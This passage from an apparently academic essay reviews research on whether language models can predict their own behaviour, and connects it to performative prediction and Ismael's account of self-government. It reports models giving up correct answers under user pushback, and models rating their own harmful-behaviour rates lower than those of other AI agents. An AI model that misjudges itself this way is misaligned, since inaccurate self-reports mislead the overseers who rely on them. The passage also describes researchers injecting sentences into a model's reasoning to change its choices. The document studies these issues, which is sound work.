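*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. It compared models' predictions with their behaviour on nine tests. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, with a separate rate for each school subject. The twelve set-ups included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model predicted its own rates and, separately, those of "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between these predictions and the model's actual behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean that they were no guide to it.

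| What the model saw | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general. When the models were shown the exact questions, *other* models' predictions about themselves were a better guide to a model's behaviour (0.35) than its own predictions. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

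AI models can wrongly predict how a misleading statement will affect their answers. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When the researchers separately asked each model whether the statement would change its answer, both answered no. Training improved several open models' predictions about themselves, but the researchers don't think this shows that the models gained privileged access.

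Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on the results of experiments that changed the models' prompts. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". After training on many such cases, models got better at predicting which changes would alter their behaviour, even with kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on.

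The evidence is also divided on whether models can predict whether their own answers are correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) argues that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge, because models tend to get the same questions right. On factual questions where the models disagreed, classifiers predicted a model's correctness about 5% better when they used that model's internal activity rather than another model's. This shows that the model contains information about its own correctness, but not that it can use that information when asked.

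Some researchers test for self-knowledge by adding a pattern associated with a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity and asking whether the model notices anything unusual. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed a strict version of this test about 20% of the time, but that its writer couldn't reproduce the effect on Llama. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often still reported that somebody had tampered with their internal activity. They may have detected something odd without identifying its source.

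*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. That seems fair, but Ismael's argument doesn't depend on privileged access, because she never claims that an agent can predict itself better than other people can predict it.

None of these experiments tested what happens when a model sees a prediction of its choice before choosing. Binder, Naphade, Zeng, Blandfort and their colleagues asked for the prediction in one conversation and measured the behaviour in others, where the model did not see the prediction. Song and colleagues compared what a model said with probabilities they had measured separately. Karvonen and colleagues asked their questions after the model had answered.

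Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some of the models' predictions about themselves but also changed the behaviour they were predicting, so a trained model's predictions partly described how it behaved before training. This is a kind of interference, but it happened because the training altered the model, not because the model read a prediction and took it into account.

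### Forecasts that reach the people they describe

Forecasts of human behaviour often reach the people who are choosing. A navigation app may recommend a quick route over a bridge, and so many drivers follow it that the bridge becomes congested. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses congestion like this to introduce performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo and colleagues made it a branch of machine learning in 2020. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the field goes back to the work of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s on forecasts that remain true after publication.

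A machine-learning system often learns from data that its own earlier forecasts have changed. If a navigation app trains on a week when everybody crowded onto one bridge, it may send everybody elsewhere the next week, and then back again. Perdomo and colleagues call a system performatively stable if its predictions match the outcomes they produce, so retraining it on those outcomes would leave it unchanged.

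A stable system can still give its owners a false picture of its accuracy. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app that learns from its current users to make predictions about everyone who might use it. In the worst case, the current users do what the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the app looks most accurate when it would do worst with new users. They prove a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning about the world from the results.

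Sometimes no single published forecast can be right, as with the supporters who stay at home once a newspaper forecasts a win. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Suppose the government orders social distancing if forecasters put the probability of a surge in cases above 50%, and there will be a surge if, and only if, it doesn't. The forecasters can escape by making two conditional forecasts instead:

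P(surge | distancing) = 0

P(surge | no distancing) = 1

Both forecasts are correct whatever the government does after reading them, because they affect the number of cases only through the government's decision. If they also frightened people into staying at home, the forecasters would have to account for that too.

The conditional forecasts are also more useful to the government, which needs to know what each policy would do, not which one it will choose. Ismael similarly advises treating one's own decision as a free variable.

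*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately by a statistical standard, however people react. Forecasts meet this standard if certain tests can't tell the real outcomes apart from outcomes generated according to the forecasts. The result therefore need not contradict the Covid example. Suppose the forecasters choose at random between announcing 49% and 51%. A surge then follows about half the time, so the forecasts would pass a test that groups them together but fail one that separates them. Perdomo adds that such accurate predictions are often undesirable. For instance, a hospital could predict deaths very accurately by refusing to treat the patients it expected to die.

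Researchers can also test whether a forecast affects its outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a published prediction as an intervention, and *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses tests based on interventions to detect such effects. The question is whether these two probabilities differ for similar people:

P(outcome | do(forecast high))

P(outcome | do(forecast low))

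If a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, that outcome isn't stable relative to the forecast, in Ismael's sense. In performative prediction, however, a machine usually makes the forecast and people take it into account when they decide what to do. The research therefore shows that such interference is common and measurable, but not that the machine itself has an open future.

### Agents that expect their own actions

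In most theories of machine learning, the agent predicts the world and treats its own actions as inputs from outside. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) put the agent inside the world it predicts. Their agents consider many possible universes, each including the agent's own behaviour. As an agent learns which universe it lives in, it gets better at predicting both what it will observe and what it will do.

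Such an agent treats its actions as evidence. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a computer that may be running a similar program, with the payoffs from Taylor's example, in which each player gets 10 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. Let q be the probability that the two make the same choice. Then

value of cooperating = 10q

value of defecting = 10(1 − q) + 1 = 11 − 10q

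The agent cooperates if q is above 0.55. This follows evidential decision theory, in which the best act is the one that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had done. Under causal decision theory, the agent should defect whatever q is.

Ortega and colleagues warn against treating one's own acts as evidence, and Meulemans and colleagues recommend it, but they disagree less than it seems. The imitator at the two doors went wrong because it used a model of the expert to interpret its own behaviour. An agent with an accurate model of itself would know that it picks doors without knowing where the prize is, so its probability for the left door would stay at one half even if it counted its pick as evidence. The two computers, however, do tend to choose alike. The remaining dispute is whether such a correlation should guide one computer's choice when that choice doesn't cause the other's.

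Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, eventually become accurate if the true universe is among those it considers. The agent still chooses by comparing what it expects from each option, so accurate self-prediction doesn't replace its decisions. This fits Ismael's later view, that agents can often predict themselves and still have to choose, better than her earlier claim that their beliefs can't settle until they have chosen. However, if the agent becomes completely certain that it won't take some option, it faces the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem.

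These results concern idealised agents. In the most general version, the agent considers every universe a computer could simulate, which no real machine could do. Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless see a resemblance to current AI agents built on language models, which also predict actions and observations with a single model.

### How could an experiment test Ismael's account?

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closer to the case Ismael has in mind, because its researchers showed a model a claim about its choice before it chose. They interrupted language models that were reasoning about their next move on a grid and added a sentence, in the model's own voice, saying that on a second look some other move was correct. This was the move the model ranked second at that point. The table covers the 201 cases in which the model was not already going to make that move.

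| Probability, when interrupted, of the move the model went on to make | How often the added sentence changed its preferred move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90% |
| 95% or above | 62.5% |

The researchers used neutral sentences of a similar form as a control and concluded that the effect came mainly from what the added sentence said. Adding a claim about the choice to a model's reasoning can therefore change the result. But the added sentence said that a move was correct rather than predicting that the model would make it, so a model that relies on its own reasoning would have some reason to switch moves. A tendency to repeat the last move mentioned in the text would also produce the same result.

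A better experiment would give the model a reason to respond to the prediction itself. Suppose a model has to send a parcel by one of two roads, and copies of it choose the north road 80 times out of 100. The researchers tell a new copy that it will probably choose the north road. In one version, a thief has read the same prediction and is waiting there. In the other, a helper has read it and is waiting there to speed the parcel along. With invented figures, the results might be any of these:

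| | Chooses north when the thief is waiting | Chooses north when the helper is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the prediction | 10% | 95% |
| Repeats the prediction | 95% | 95% |
| Ignores the prediction | 80% | 80% |

Only the first row would support Ismael's claim that a decision-maker can use a prediction of its own choice as one more piece of information. The second would show that the prediction interferes with the choice, but only because the model does whatever is suggested to it. In the third, the prediction doesn't reach the process that decides, as with Pippa's guess that she would stay in Michigan. The researchers would also have to check that the model could use an ordinary warning about a thief, since a model that couldn't would fail for reasons unrelated to self-prediction.

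A single model that ignored a prediction about itself wouldn't refute Ismael, because she thinks self-government comes in degrees. Her view would suffer more if many systems compared options well and used every other kind of information, but could never use information about their own future choices. That would break the link she draws between governing oneself and being able to respond to such predictions.

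Even a model that always used the prediction could be predictable to an outsider. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that a simple statistical tool could estimate a model's later behaviour from its internal activity. Researchers could use such a tool to forecast how the model would respond to the warning about the thief, as long as they didn't show the model that second forecast.
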